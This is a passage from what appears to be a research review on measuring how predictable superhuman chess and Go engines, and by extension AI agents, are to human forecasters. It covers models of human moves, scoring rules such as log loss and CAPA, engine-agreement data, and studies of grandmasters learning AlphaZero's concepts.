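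A controlled comparison gives better evidence that Stockfish's scores improve the predictions. Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions of the model on the same positions, one with the scores and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Adding them cut log loss by a further 2.3 percent for players rated in the 2800s, 5.1 percent for those in the 2900s and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. Engine analysis was available for all of these players, so missing analysis can't explain why the gain grows with rating.

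Carlson relates the results to earlier research on expertise. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon traced the masters' advantage to perception, because masters notice the right moves to consider. Carlson treats Maia-3 as a model of this recognition and Stockfish as a stand-in for the calculation that follows. On this reading, recognition explains most moves even at the top level, since Maia-3 predicts 61 percent of moves at ratings above 3000 without any search, and checking a few moves deeply explains some of the rest.

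The largest gain fits this account. The engine scores cut log loss by 41 percent in the 886 positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was worse than the best move by at least the value of a pawn and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. But these positions were picked because the human made Stockfish's choice, so any model that shifts probability towards that choice will do well on them. Where players chose something else, the engine scores made predictions about 4 percent worse. The rate at which strong players avoided such mistakes is more informative. When Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than the best move, players rated above 2800 avoided it 69 percent of the time and players above 3000 avoided it 83 percent of the time.

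Strong players might also be repeating moves they had memorised from engines. Carlson tested this by building a similar system for the board game Go. Engines could not yet beat professionals in 2014 and 2015, so professionals can't have copied their moves from superhuman engines in those years. Search evidence still improved predictions for professionals by 1.8 percent in games from that period, compared with 2.2 percent in games from 2025. It made almost no difference for amateurs.

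Stockfish may also be making up for weak recognition in Maia-3, which is harder to rule out. All players above 2600 shared one of the 22 rating groups in Maia-3's training data, so the model had little chance to learn how a 3000-rated player differs from a 2700-rated one. In one position, raising the rating to 3200 cut the probability of the favourite move from 65 to 27 percent, and Carlson thinks the training data cannot justify that change. A bigger network also does better without any search. On rapid games by players rated 2500 to 2800, the 79-million-parameter Maia-3 predicted 61.2 percent of moves, compared with 58.8 percent for the smaller Maia-3. Matilda therefore shows that elite moves reflect tactical facts that the smaller Maia-3 misses, but not whether the players calculate those facts or see them at a glance.

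### Why accuracy stays far below 100 percent

People with the same rating play different moves in the same position. If 60 percent of 1500-rated players capture a pawn, 25 percent retreat and 15 percent castle, the best prediction is the capture, and it is wrong 40 percent of the time. The accuracy of a model given only the position and the rating can't exceed the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged across positions. Tang and colleagues add that even one person won't always make the same choice twice, so knowing who is playing would not bring accuracy to 100 percent either.

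Predictions about groups avoid some of this randomness. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether a person's next move would be a blunder, and it was right 68 percent of the time from the board alone. For positions that many people had faced, they predicted whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered, and their best network was right 77 percent of the time. They suggest that grouping the decisions reduces the noise, although the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames and may have been easier to predict for other reasons.

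Monroe and colleagues separate the uncertainty that no model can remove from the uncertainty that a better model could. Weak players have simple ideas but choose erratically, and accuracy in predicting their moves seems to level off at around 50 percent however large the network is. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model. In line with this, larger networks improved predictions most for strong players, while giving the model earlier positions from the game helped most with weak ones.

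The limit also depends on what information the forecaster has, so some of what looks like chance to one forecaster is predictable to another. For a small version of Maia-3, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, and adding 31 gave no further gain. In *Otter* (2026), a model that takes account of the clock and the history of the game predicted 55.2 percent of moves, compared with 47.6 percent for a version given only the position. Carlson reports that earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 points by training Maia further on one person's games, but needed at least 5,000 games from that person.

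Stronger human players usually make more predictable moves. Siu and Istead found that prediction accuracy generally rose with the ratings of both players, as Dennett's argument about rational agents would suggest. Maia-3's accuracy dips above a rating of 2800, and Monroe and colleagues left open whether the best players really are less predictable. Carlson's table suggests that they aren't, because accuracy keeps rising, reaching 68 percent, when the forecaster has an engine's help. The dip therefore came at least partly from the forecaster's limits.

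### Turning a human model round

All of these systems predict human moves. To measure how predictable an AI is, a researcher has to give one of them the positions the AI faced and check how much probability it assigned to the AI's moves. The rating entered then describes the people whose expectations are being tested, rather than the player who made the moves. A researcher could enter 1500 to see how natural an engine's choices look to an average player, and 2500 for a strong one, but the setting becomes unreliable above 2600.

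An engine's predictability score should be compared with a human score. A model that predicts 45 percent of an engine's moves may predict only 57 percent of the moves people make in similar positions, in which case the engine is 12 points less predictable than people, rather than 55.

Like the grandmasters' puzzle answers, forecasts from a model of human play show what people would play themselves, not what they would expect an engine to play. Maia-3's score could therefore understate how well people who know engines would predict an engine's moves.

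Matilda would be a poor choice for this purpose despite its higher accuracy. Its forecasts use Stockfish's analysis, so it might easily predict Stockfish's moves even when unaided people would find them hard to predict.

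## How can human predictability be put into numbers?

A human model set to a rating *r* assigns a probability *q*(*a*) to each action *a* an agent could take. The researcher then scores this forecast against the action the agent took.

In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to language-model agents, using psychological tasks instead of chess. For each of 25 tasks, including gambling games and memory tests, they trained a small neural network to predict people's responses. They then froze the networks, had the agents do the tasks, and recorded the probability each network assigned to the agents' choices. Researchers have published most of the formulas below as scores for predictions of human chess moves. Using them to score predictions of an engine's moves applies the standard definitions directly.

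### Scoring a forecast

Top-1 agreement counts how often the agent takes the action to which the forecaster gave the highest probability *q*. It ignores confidence, so a forecaster who gives the right action a probability of 98 percent scores the same as one who gives it 34 percent and two other actions 33 percent each.

Top-*k* agreement is the share of decisions in which the agent's action is among the *k* that the forecaster thinks most likely. A supervisor who can prepare for three possible actions would want to know top-3 agreement. If *k* is large, almost any agent looks predictable. Carlson found that Maia-3's 16 top-ranked moves include the human's choice in 99.7 percent of decisions by players rated above 3000, although its top-ranked move matches that choice only 61 percent of the time.

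Expected accuracy is the average probability that the forecaster gave to the action taken. Siu and Istead report it alongside top-1 agreement, and the two can rank models differently. When they trained UniMaia further with clock information and extra prediction tasks, its top-1 agreement on blitz games fell from 55.5 to 54.7 percent, but its expected accuracy rose from 42.2 to 43.8 percent.

Log loss is the average surprise, −log₂ *q*(*a*), where *q*(*a*) is the forecast probability of the action taken. An action with a forecast probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, one with a quarter has 2 bits, and each halving adds another bit. Tang and colleagues report the closely related perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss, because top-1 agreement can hide larger improvements in the probabilities. A perplexity of 4 means the forecaster is about as uncertain as someone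 facing four equally likely moves. Maia-2's average perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the original Maia networks.

Log loss is the best main score when forecasters give probabilities, because it gives them no reason to misstate their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, but expected accuracy isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reporting those numbers gives an expected accuracy of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, but claiming to be certain of the first action gives 0.6. This incentive to misreport matters most when a study pays people for good forecasts.

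Top-1 agreement is symmetric, so if an engine picks the human's move in 41 percent of positions, the human also picks the engine's move in 41 percent. Published tests of how often engines match human moves therefore also show how often those people would have predicted the engine's move by naming their own. In games between players rated in the 1900s, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish, searching 15 plies ahead, matched the human move 41 percent of the time. The Maia network trained on such players matched Stockfish's move in 46 percent of positions across all nine test sets. The two figures come from different positions, but a network's top choice should still predict the engine's move better than one person's move does, because it leaves out individual slips.

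Log loss is asymmetric, so predicting an agent from human behavior can give a different score from predicting people from the agent's behavior. Suppose people take an action 10 percent of the time and an agent always takes it. A model of human behavior would have a loss of 3.32 bits on the agent's choice. A forecaster who expected people to behave like the agent would give every other action a probability of zero, and the loss would be infinite the first time somebody took one. Researchers avoid infinite losses by setting a minimum probability, which they should report. Cao and colleagues set theirs at one in a trillion, so a single action at the minimum has a loss of about 40 bits and adds 0.4 bits to the average of 100 decisions.

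### The agent's randomness and the forecaster's error

Log loss splits exactly into a part due to the agent's randomness and a part due to the forecaster's error. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action *a*, the expected surprise is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) gives

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

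The entropy H(p) measures the agent's own randomness and is zero if the agent always does the same thing in that situation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures the forecaster's error about the agent. It is never negative, and is zero only if the forecaster has every probability right.

The table shows four invented agents facing a forecaster with *q* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Agent | Top-1 agreement | Expected accuracy | Expected surprise (bits) | Randomness | Forecaster error |
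|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first action | 100% | 60% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Samples from *q* | 60% | 46% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Picks each action equally often | 33% | 33% | 1.93 | 1.58 | 0.35 |
| Always takes the third action | 0% | 10% | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |

The agent that samples from *q* matches the human model exactly, yet it causes more surprise than the agent that always takes the first action. Low surprise therefore doesn't show that an agent acts like a person, because the agent may only be repeating what people do most often.

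Cao and colleagues found this effect in practice when they gave agents built on three language models several kinds of memory of their earlier choices and results. Memory cut the average surprise by 0.24 bits per decision compared with having none. For the two models whose action probabilities they could recover, more consistent choices accounted for 76 to 95 percent of the improvement under three of the four kinds of memory. The divergence from the human model grew under the fourth, which retrieved past events similar to the current one. Consistency helps someone who only wants to know what the agent will do next, but it isn't evidence that the agent has come to think more like a person.

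An agent can also be predictable because it is incompetent, as one of their tasks shows. In the N-back task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. People usually answer "non-match". A program that always gave this answer would do no better than chance, but its surprise under the human model would be only 0.36 bits per decision, compared with 0.66 for real people. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered "non-match" 96 percent of the time when it had no memory. With its full history, its accuracy (averaged over matches and non-matches) rose from 50 to 78 percent, and its surprise rose from 0.53 to 0.68 bits. Greater capability made it less predictable here, although in most of the tasks performance and fit with the human model improved together.

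Splitting the surprise requires an estimate of *p*. A chess engine that always plays the same move in a position has no entropy, so all of the surprise is forecaster error. Language models usually sample their outputs, but some interfaces reveal the probabilities. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes an agent with 17 possible actions, 16 tool calls and a reply to the user, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. The probability of each tool call is the probability that the model's next token starts a tool call, multiplied by the probability that the model then names that tool. The remaining probability belongs to the reply. The calculation is harder if the model reasons in writing before it acts, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same action. The researcher may then have to run the agent many times in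 the same situation and count how often it takes each action.

Forecaster error also has two possible causes, unfamiliarity with the agent and lack of skill. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to separate them. It defines the *V*-entropy as the lowest expected surprise achievable by any model in *V*, the set of models a forecaster is able to use. If *V* contains every forecasting method available to a 1500-rated chess player, the gap between the player's current surprise and the *V*-entropy is what they could gain by getting to know the engine. They cannot close the remaining gap between the *V*-entropy and the engine's own entropy. Nobody can list all those methods, but training players gives an estimate of the *V*-entropy. A deterministic engine has zero entropy, so if players' average surprise at its moves starts at 2.5 bits and levels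 off at 1.8 after long practice, about 0.7 bits came from unfamiliarity and up to 1.8 from lack of skill.

### Drawing the curve

To draw a predictability curve, the researcher repeats the measurement with engines of increasing strength and plots average surprise against engine rating, with a separate curve for each forecaster rating. If the surprise for a 1500-rated forecaster rises from 2.0 bits with a 2000-rated engine to 2.6 bits with a 3000-rated one, the slope is 0.06 bits per 100 points. Because the curve may fall before it rises, it makes sense to report separate slopes for engines weaker and stronger than the forecaster.

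Comparing several curves can test Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. If he is right, a 2500-rated engine should surprise a 2000-rated forecaster about as much as a 2000-rated engine surprises a 1500-rated one. The ratings must be on a common scale, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that the internal ratings of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, are not comparable with those on Lichess.

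Averages can hide the decisions that matter most to a supervisor. Suppose a forecaster's surprisal is 1.5 bits for each of one engine's 100 decisions, while for another engine it is 1.2 bits for 95 decisions and 7.2 bits for the other five. Both average 1.5 bits, but the second engine made five moves that the forecaster had given less than a 1 percent chance. A study should therefore report both the overall average and the average over the worst few percent of decisions, and draw a curve for each.

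For comparison with a human score, Cao and colleagues place an agent on a scale between random choice and human behaviour:

completeness = (L_random − L_agent) / (L_random − L_human),

where each L is an average surprise. If random moves cost 5 bits, human moves 2 and an engine's moves 2.6, the engine's completeness is 2.4/3, or 0.8. A score above 1 means that the agent surprises the human model less than people do.

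The researcher must also decide whether to use positions from human games or from the engine's own. Using the same human positions for every engine makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out any tendency of a strong engine to steer the game into positions that people judge badly. Cao and colleagues compared agents that followed a fixed, human-like sequence of events with agents whose own choices affected what happened next. In a game with two rounds of doors, the options in the second round differed between the two conditions 67 percent of the time. The kind of memory that scored best also changed in four of eight comparisons.

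Decisions within a game are related, so treating each one as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Carlson estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole players, and Cao and colleagues resampled whole tasks. A study of engines could resample whole games.

### Stakes, plans and outcomes

An unexpected choice matters much more when it could lose the game than when it is between two equally good moves, so a researcher can multiply the surprise of each decision by a weight for its stakes and divide the total by the sum of the weights. Suppose an agent makes nine decisions that each have a surprise of 0.5 bits and one percentage point of winning chance at stake, and one that has a surprise of 6 bits and 21 points at stake. Weighting by those points raises the average surprise from 1.05 bits to 4.35.

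McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted chess positions by the difference in winning chances between the best move and the second best, and found that human moves were easier to predict when the difference was large. Weighting decisions by this difference would give the most weight to the easiest ones, because in many positions where it is large, the one good move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. The spread in winning chances among the moves people commonly consider would probably be a better weight. For a software agent, the weight could be the worst damage its available actions might do.

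The weights should depend on the situation and not on what the agent then does, because otherwise the score is no longer proper. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of deleting important files, and deletions count nine times as much as other outcomes, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting 50 percent.

Single actions are sometimes too narrow to forecast, since two different moves may serve the same plan. The forecaster's probability for a group of actions is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If the second and third actions in the earlier example are both retreats, the surprise for the agent that always takes the third falls from 3.32 bits to 1.32. Merging actions can lower the surprise but never raise it, so researchers should fix the groups before seeing the results. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* uses groups to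 track, for example, how likely an agent is to check the current state again before going on. What Bellot and colleagues call weak predictability requires only two groups, the actions the observer has ruled out and all the others.

Scores for single actions can also miss patterns across many decisions. In the game with doors, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history had a completeness of 1.25, which makes it look more predictable than people. But it repeated its previous first choice 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent in simulated human play, so the human model would have greatly overestimated how often the agent switched doors.

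The same formula can score forecasts of results. If a forecaster gives an engine a 70 percent chance of winning and it wins, the surprise is 0.51 bits. The surprise of a sequence is the sum of the surprises of its steps, so 40 moves at 1.5 bits each add up to 60 bits. Vingean uncertainty describes this situation, in which the result is much easier to predict than the moves. Maia-3 could supply both forecasts, since Monroe and colleagues trained it to predict wins, draws and losses as well as moves, although its forecasts of results reflect what usually happens when people play on from a position.

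### Correcting for shared competence

A good forecaster and a good agent will often agree simply because both find the right action. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this. It was designed to compare language models on multiple-choice questions, but it can also compare a human model with an agent.

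Goel and colleagues based their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), on error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues had introduced to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. If two independent systems are each right 90 percent of the time, they will both be right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent, so 82 percent agreement is no evidence of similarity. Error consistency accounts for this chance agreement, but unlike CAPA, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the probabilities the systems assign to their answers.

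The observed agreement is the probability that the two systems would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions:

c_obs = average of Σ p₁(a) p₂(a).

When one system is a human model and the other an agent, this is the expected accuracy defined earlier. The chance agreement depends on m₁ and m₂, the average probabilities that the two systems give to the correct option. It assumes that they are otherwise independent and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. With *n* options per question,

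c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1),

and

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means the systems agree exactly as often as expected from their accuracy. A positive score means they agree more often than that, and a negative score less often.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives the correct one of four actions an average probability of 0.6.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
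|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the correct action | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance agreement | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| CAPA | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The forecaster predicts the stronger agent correctly more often, but mainly because both tend to find the correct action. After CAPA adjusts for this, the stronger agent is less similar to the forecaster than the weaker agent is. CAPA can therefore separate Dennett's reason for expecting capable agents to be predictable from any similarity between their mistakes and people's. It should not replace uncorrected agreement, because a supervisor's correct prediction counts whatever the reason for it.

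CAPA is harder to use with the strongest agents because it needs a correct answer for every decision. If researchers treat an engine's own moves as correct and the engine always plays them, *m*₂ is 1 and both the observed and the chance agreement equal *m*₁, so CAPA is zero however well people predict the engine. Researchers therefore need a stronger, independent judge, which may not exist for the world's best engine. Chess positions also often have several equally good moves, but CAPA assumes only one. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues recommend counting exact matches and using the product of the two accuracies as the chance agreement, since two independent systems are very unlikely to write the same wrong answer.

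"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 language models using CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model in place of a human forecaster. A capable model may predict another's errors because it shares them, and a study that relied on it would then overstate how well people could predict those errors.

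## Did chess and Go programs become less predictable as they passed human strength?

The closest published result to a predictability curve for chess engines suggests that they did not become less predictable as they passed human strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the same positions to their Maia networks and to several versions each of Leela and Stockfish, and counted how often each pair chose the same move. They wanted to compare families of models, but each Maia network imitates people of one rating, so its agreement with increasingly strong engines also shows how predictable those engines are to such people.

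### From beginner to superhuman engine

The first three columns of figures show how often each engine chose the same move as the Maia networks trained on players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s. The last column shows the engine's highest match rate with actual human moves across the nine rating groups.

| Engine | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
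| Leela 1000 | 32% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Leela 1600 | 39% | 37% | 36% | 31% |
| Leela 2200 | 48% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| Leela 3200 | 57% | 60% | 63% | 46% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 43% | 45% | 46% | 39% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 38% | 39% | 40% | 35% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 41% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 41% | 44% | 46% | 41% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 42% | 44% | 46% | 41% |

Leela's versions are snapshots from its training. Each is numbered by its rating on Leela's own scale, where McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe 3000 as superhuman. Stockfish's versions differ in how many plies (single moves by either player) they search.

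The weakest Leela, which plays almost at random, chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 28 percent of positions, and the strongest did in 63 percent. The strongest Leela matched the version rated 2700 in only 62 percent. Maia 1900, which models good amateurs, therefore predicted the superhuman engine about as well as an earlier version of that engine did.

The curve looks different for Maia 1100, a weaker forecaster. It was the best of the three networks at predicting the weakest Leela and the worst at predicting the strongest. Its agreement with Leela was also levelling off, rising 6 points between Leela 2200 and Leela 2700, to 54 percent, but only 3 points between Leela 2700 and Leela 3200. These results would fit a curve that peaks earlier for weaker forecasters and then falls. However, only one version of Leela in the table is above 3000, so the data cannot show whether any of the curves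 falls at higher ratings.

Stockfish's agreement with Maia 1900 stayed between 40 and 46 percent and barely changed between depths 9 and 15, although these versions differ considerably in strength. So longer training made Leela more predictable, while deeper search barely changed how predictable Stockfish was. This doesn't establish that training and search have different effects in general, because the two engines also evaluate positions differently, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg don't state how much search Leela used.

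Leela 3200, a superhuman engine, agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in 47 percent of positions, compared with 46 percent for the model of amateurs. Stockfish's own top move stayed the same in only 68 percent of positions when Carlson increased its search from 14 plies to 21. Many chess positions offer several moves of nearly equal value, so a forecaster can judge a position correctly and still miss the engine's choice.

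The positions all came from games between people rated from the 1100s to the 1900s. Engines may be harder to predict in positions from their own games.

Later work has mostly used engines to predict people. Tang and colleagues, for instance, compared Maia-2 with Stockfish and Leela at predicting human moves. But in Carlson's more recent data, players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move in 24,203 of 49,332 decisions, so they would have predicted it 49 percent of the time by naming their own moves. The figure for players rated in the 1900s in the 2020 study was 41 percent. The two studies used different positions and versions of Stockfish, and Carlson's Stockfish analysis covered only the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely. Still, the difference is consistent with stronger players being better at predicting engines.

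Lichess games could also be used to draw a modern version of the curve. Carlson left out accounts marked as engines or cheats, which made 76 to 98 percent of the moves in the unfiltered data for ratings above 3000. Running Maia-3 on the declared engines' games would show how well it predicts their moves in positions they reached themselves.

### AlphaGo Zero and the professionals

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. They then tested how often each network's most probable move matched the move a professional had played.

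| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

(A block is a group of layers, so the third network is about twice as deep as the others.)

The self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, even though its network was worse at predicting professional moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. But the larger self-taught network, which had trained for much longer, was closer to the professionals than the smaller one, so further progress without human games made the network slightly more like people.

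Here too, predicting people's moves was a separate skill from predicting the outcome. The self-taught networks were better at forecasting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error (lower is better) of 0.177 for the smaller network and 0.180 for the larger, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

During training, some of AlphaGo Zero's habits came to resemble those of human professionals and then diverged from them. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do. It later rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually it preferred variations that professionals didn't know.

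The percentages all describe the network's first choice before any search, not the full program's move. On Silver and colleagues' Elo scale, the larger network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was rated 3,739. So the network that matched 51.3 percent of professional moves was not clearly superhuman, and the paper doesn't report how often the superhuman program matched them.

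### Do experts go wrong half the time?

In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin Leech argued from these results that the best human Go players must make suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero is far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on about half of their moves. Go has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback, which helps people learn it, so Leech expected experts in more complex fields to make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

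The argument relies on the 50 percent figure, which is for the network without search. It also leaves out that the human-trained network, which had only learned to imitate amateurs, chose a different move from the professionals 46 percent of the time. That disagreement doesn't show that the professionals were wrong in 46 percent of positions. The disagreement that could reflect AlphaGo Zero's independence from human play is the extra 3 to 5 points, though this may be too low, since a network trained on professional games would probably have predicted professionals better.

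Disagreement also doesn't imply a mistake when several moves are equally good. Leela 3200 and Stockfish chose different moves in 53 percent of chess positions. If every position had a single best move, at least one engine would be wrong in each of those positions. When only one move is best, disagreement alone doesn't show which player missed it.

Leech recognised that the argument also has the problem of treating a game as a set of independent moves. A commenter added that people may choose a move for enjoyment as well as to win, though Leech doubted that this would explain much when the stakes are high. A better test would have a stronger program estimate how much each human move reduces the chance of winning, because an expert who chooses a different move from the program half the time may barely reduce that chance.

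### Move 37

The best-known unexpected move by a game-playing program was move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016. Google DeepMind's account of the project, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of the move "being used" at 1 in 10,000. If this is read as a forecast of what a human would play, the move's surprise is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but that this move showed it was creative.

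Two games later, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. A move that unlikely (13.3 bits of surprise) is therefore not by itself a sign of superhuman ability.

Such odds are also less remarkable than they sound. At move 37, at least 325 of the board's 361 points are empty. If 200 of the possible moves each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a player has a 2 percent chance of making one of them, or about once in 50 turns. Most moves this unlikely are probably bad, and move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good.

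A move like this hardly affects an average. If a forecaster's surprise is 2 bits for each of 99 moves and 13.3 bits for the hundredth, the average is 2.11 bits.

### Grandmasters and the moves they miss

Schut and colleagues searched for chess moves of this kind, and their study of four grandmasters is the most direct test of whether top players would choose them. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions according to the published paper. Each player attempted puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's calculations, and both sets illustrated the same three or four of AlphaZero's concepts. The table shows how often each player found AlphaZero's move.

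| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, with a combined gain of 22 percentage points. If each puzzle counts as an independent trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gain runs from about 4 to 40 points. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

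The study had no control group, so it can't show that the players learned these particular concepts. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues did run a control when they taught the concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero's network. That version improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A comparable test with people would need a second group of grandmasters to study random AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test.

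The way Schut and colleagues selected the puzzles contributed a lot to the low scores in the first round. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero, to use as a student, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the example positions. Their filtering for teachable concepts removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and a further test removed 27 percent of the rest for not being distinctive enough of AlphaZero's own games. The grandmasters' initial score of 25 percent was therefore higher than the agreement between the earlier and final versions of AlphaZero on positions of this kind.

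The moves that the grandmasters missed tend not to follow the rules of thumb that people learn, such as controlling the centre, developing the pieces and getting the king to safety. These rules influence which moves people consider, and Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero is more flexible because it never learned them. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity, and it plays on both sides of the board at once. In one puzzle, it planned to push a pawn that was sheltering its own king. After reading the calculation, the grandmaster accepted the idea but called it "not natural". Training also didn't reward AlphaZero for winning quickly, so it sometimes chooses a slow win where a person would simplify the position to reduce the risk of a mistake.

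*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared the moves that Maia and Leela recommended. The two programs played as a team against Stockfish, with a random choice between their recommendations on each turn. Maia recommended more captures and checks, while Leela more often recommended moves on the edges of the board, which people tend to overlook. People are also said to overlook backward moves, but Maia was no less likely than Leela to recommend them. A forecaster who knows about these differences could correct for some of them, and should then find an engine easier to predict without getting better at chess.

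### Human concepts inside the networks

People might also find a strong engine's moves hard to foresee because it represents the position differently from how they do. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), looked for six human concepts inside a chess network with 270 million parameters and a rating of about 2750. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half). They trained simple classifiers to detect from the network's internal activity whether a position illustrated a concept.

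In the early layers, the best of these classifiers were right up to about 85 percent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human-like as the network becomes more capable.

The experiment doesn't test that claim, because the layers are successive steps in one network's calculation, not players of increasing strength. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may drop a description of the position that earlier layers already used. To test whether networks lose human concepts as they get stronger, researchers would have to compare the same stage of the calculation in networks of different strengths.

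In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) followed a network as it improved. They found that during training AlphaZero developed many representations that corresponded strongly to human concepts, even though it had never seen a human game. Monroe and colleagues likewise found features corresponding to familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, in networks built on the design they used for Maia-3. The same design added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. One type of network can therefore serve both as the best available model of human moves and as part of a superhuman engine, depending on what it is trained to predict.

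Schut and colleagues found signs of a modest difference between human and AlphaZero games. They fed positions from both into AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which its internal activity varied, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. AlphaZero's games produced about 5 percent more directions than human games in one late layer and 3 percent more in another. This is compatible with AlphaZero sharing most of its concepts with people and having a few that they lack, but the count doesn't measure how important those extra concepts are.

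### How agreement can rise while big surprises remain

The engine table and the grandmaster study sample different decisions, so their apparently opposite results may both be right. An improving engine makes fewer odd mistakes, which raises its agreement with people. Moves that people would miss lower that agreement, but if those moves are rare, it still rises overall.

Carlson's data give a rough idea of how rare such moves might be. In about 5 percent of decisions faced by players rated above 2800 (2,559 of 49,332), Maia-3's top move was worse than Stockfish's best by at least the value of a pawn. In the earlier example with 100 decisions, the superhuman agent became less predictable than a peer only when more than about 10 were too deep for the forecaster. But the share of deep decisions may be higher than 5 percent, because a 14-ply search can miss the value of a slow plan like AlphaZero's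 queen retreat, and a disadvantage smaller than a pawn can still matter between strong players.

Such decisions have little effect on overall agreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 percent of an engine's decisions are as hard to predict as the grandmasters' puzzles, and a forecaster gets 25 percent of those right and 65 percent of the rest. Overall agreement is then 63 percent, the same as between Maia 1900 and the strongest Leela. If the engine improved until the forecaster missed all the hard decisions, agreement would fall only to about 62 percent. If the forecaster also got 67 percent of the other decisions right, instead of 65, agreement would rise to about 64 percent.

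## How well do people predict language models and AI agents?

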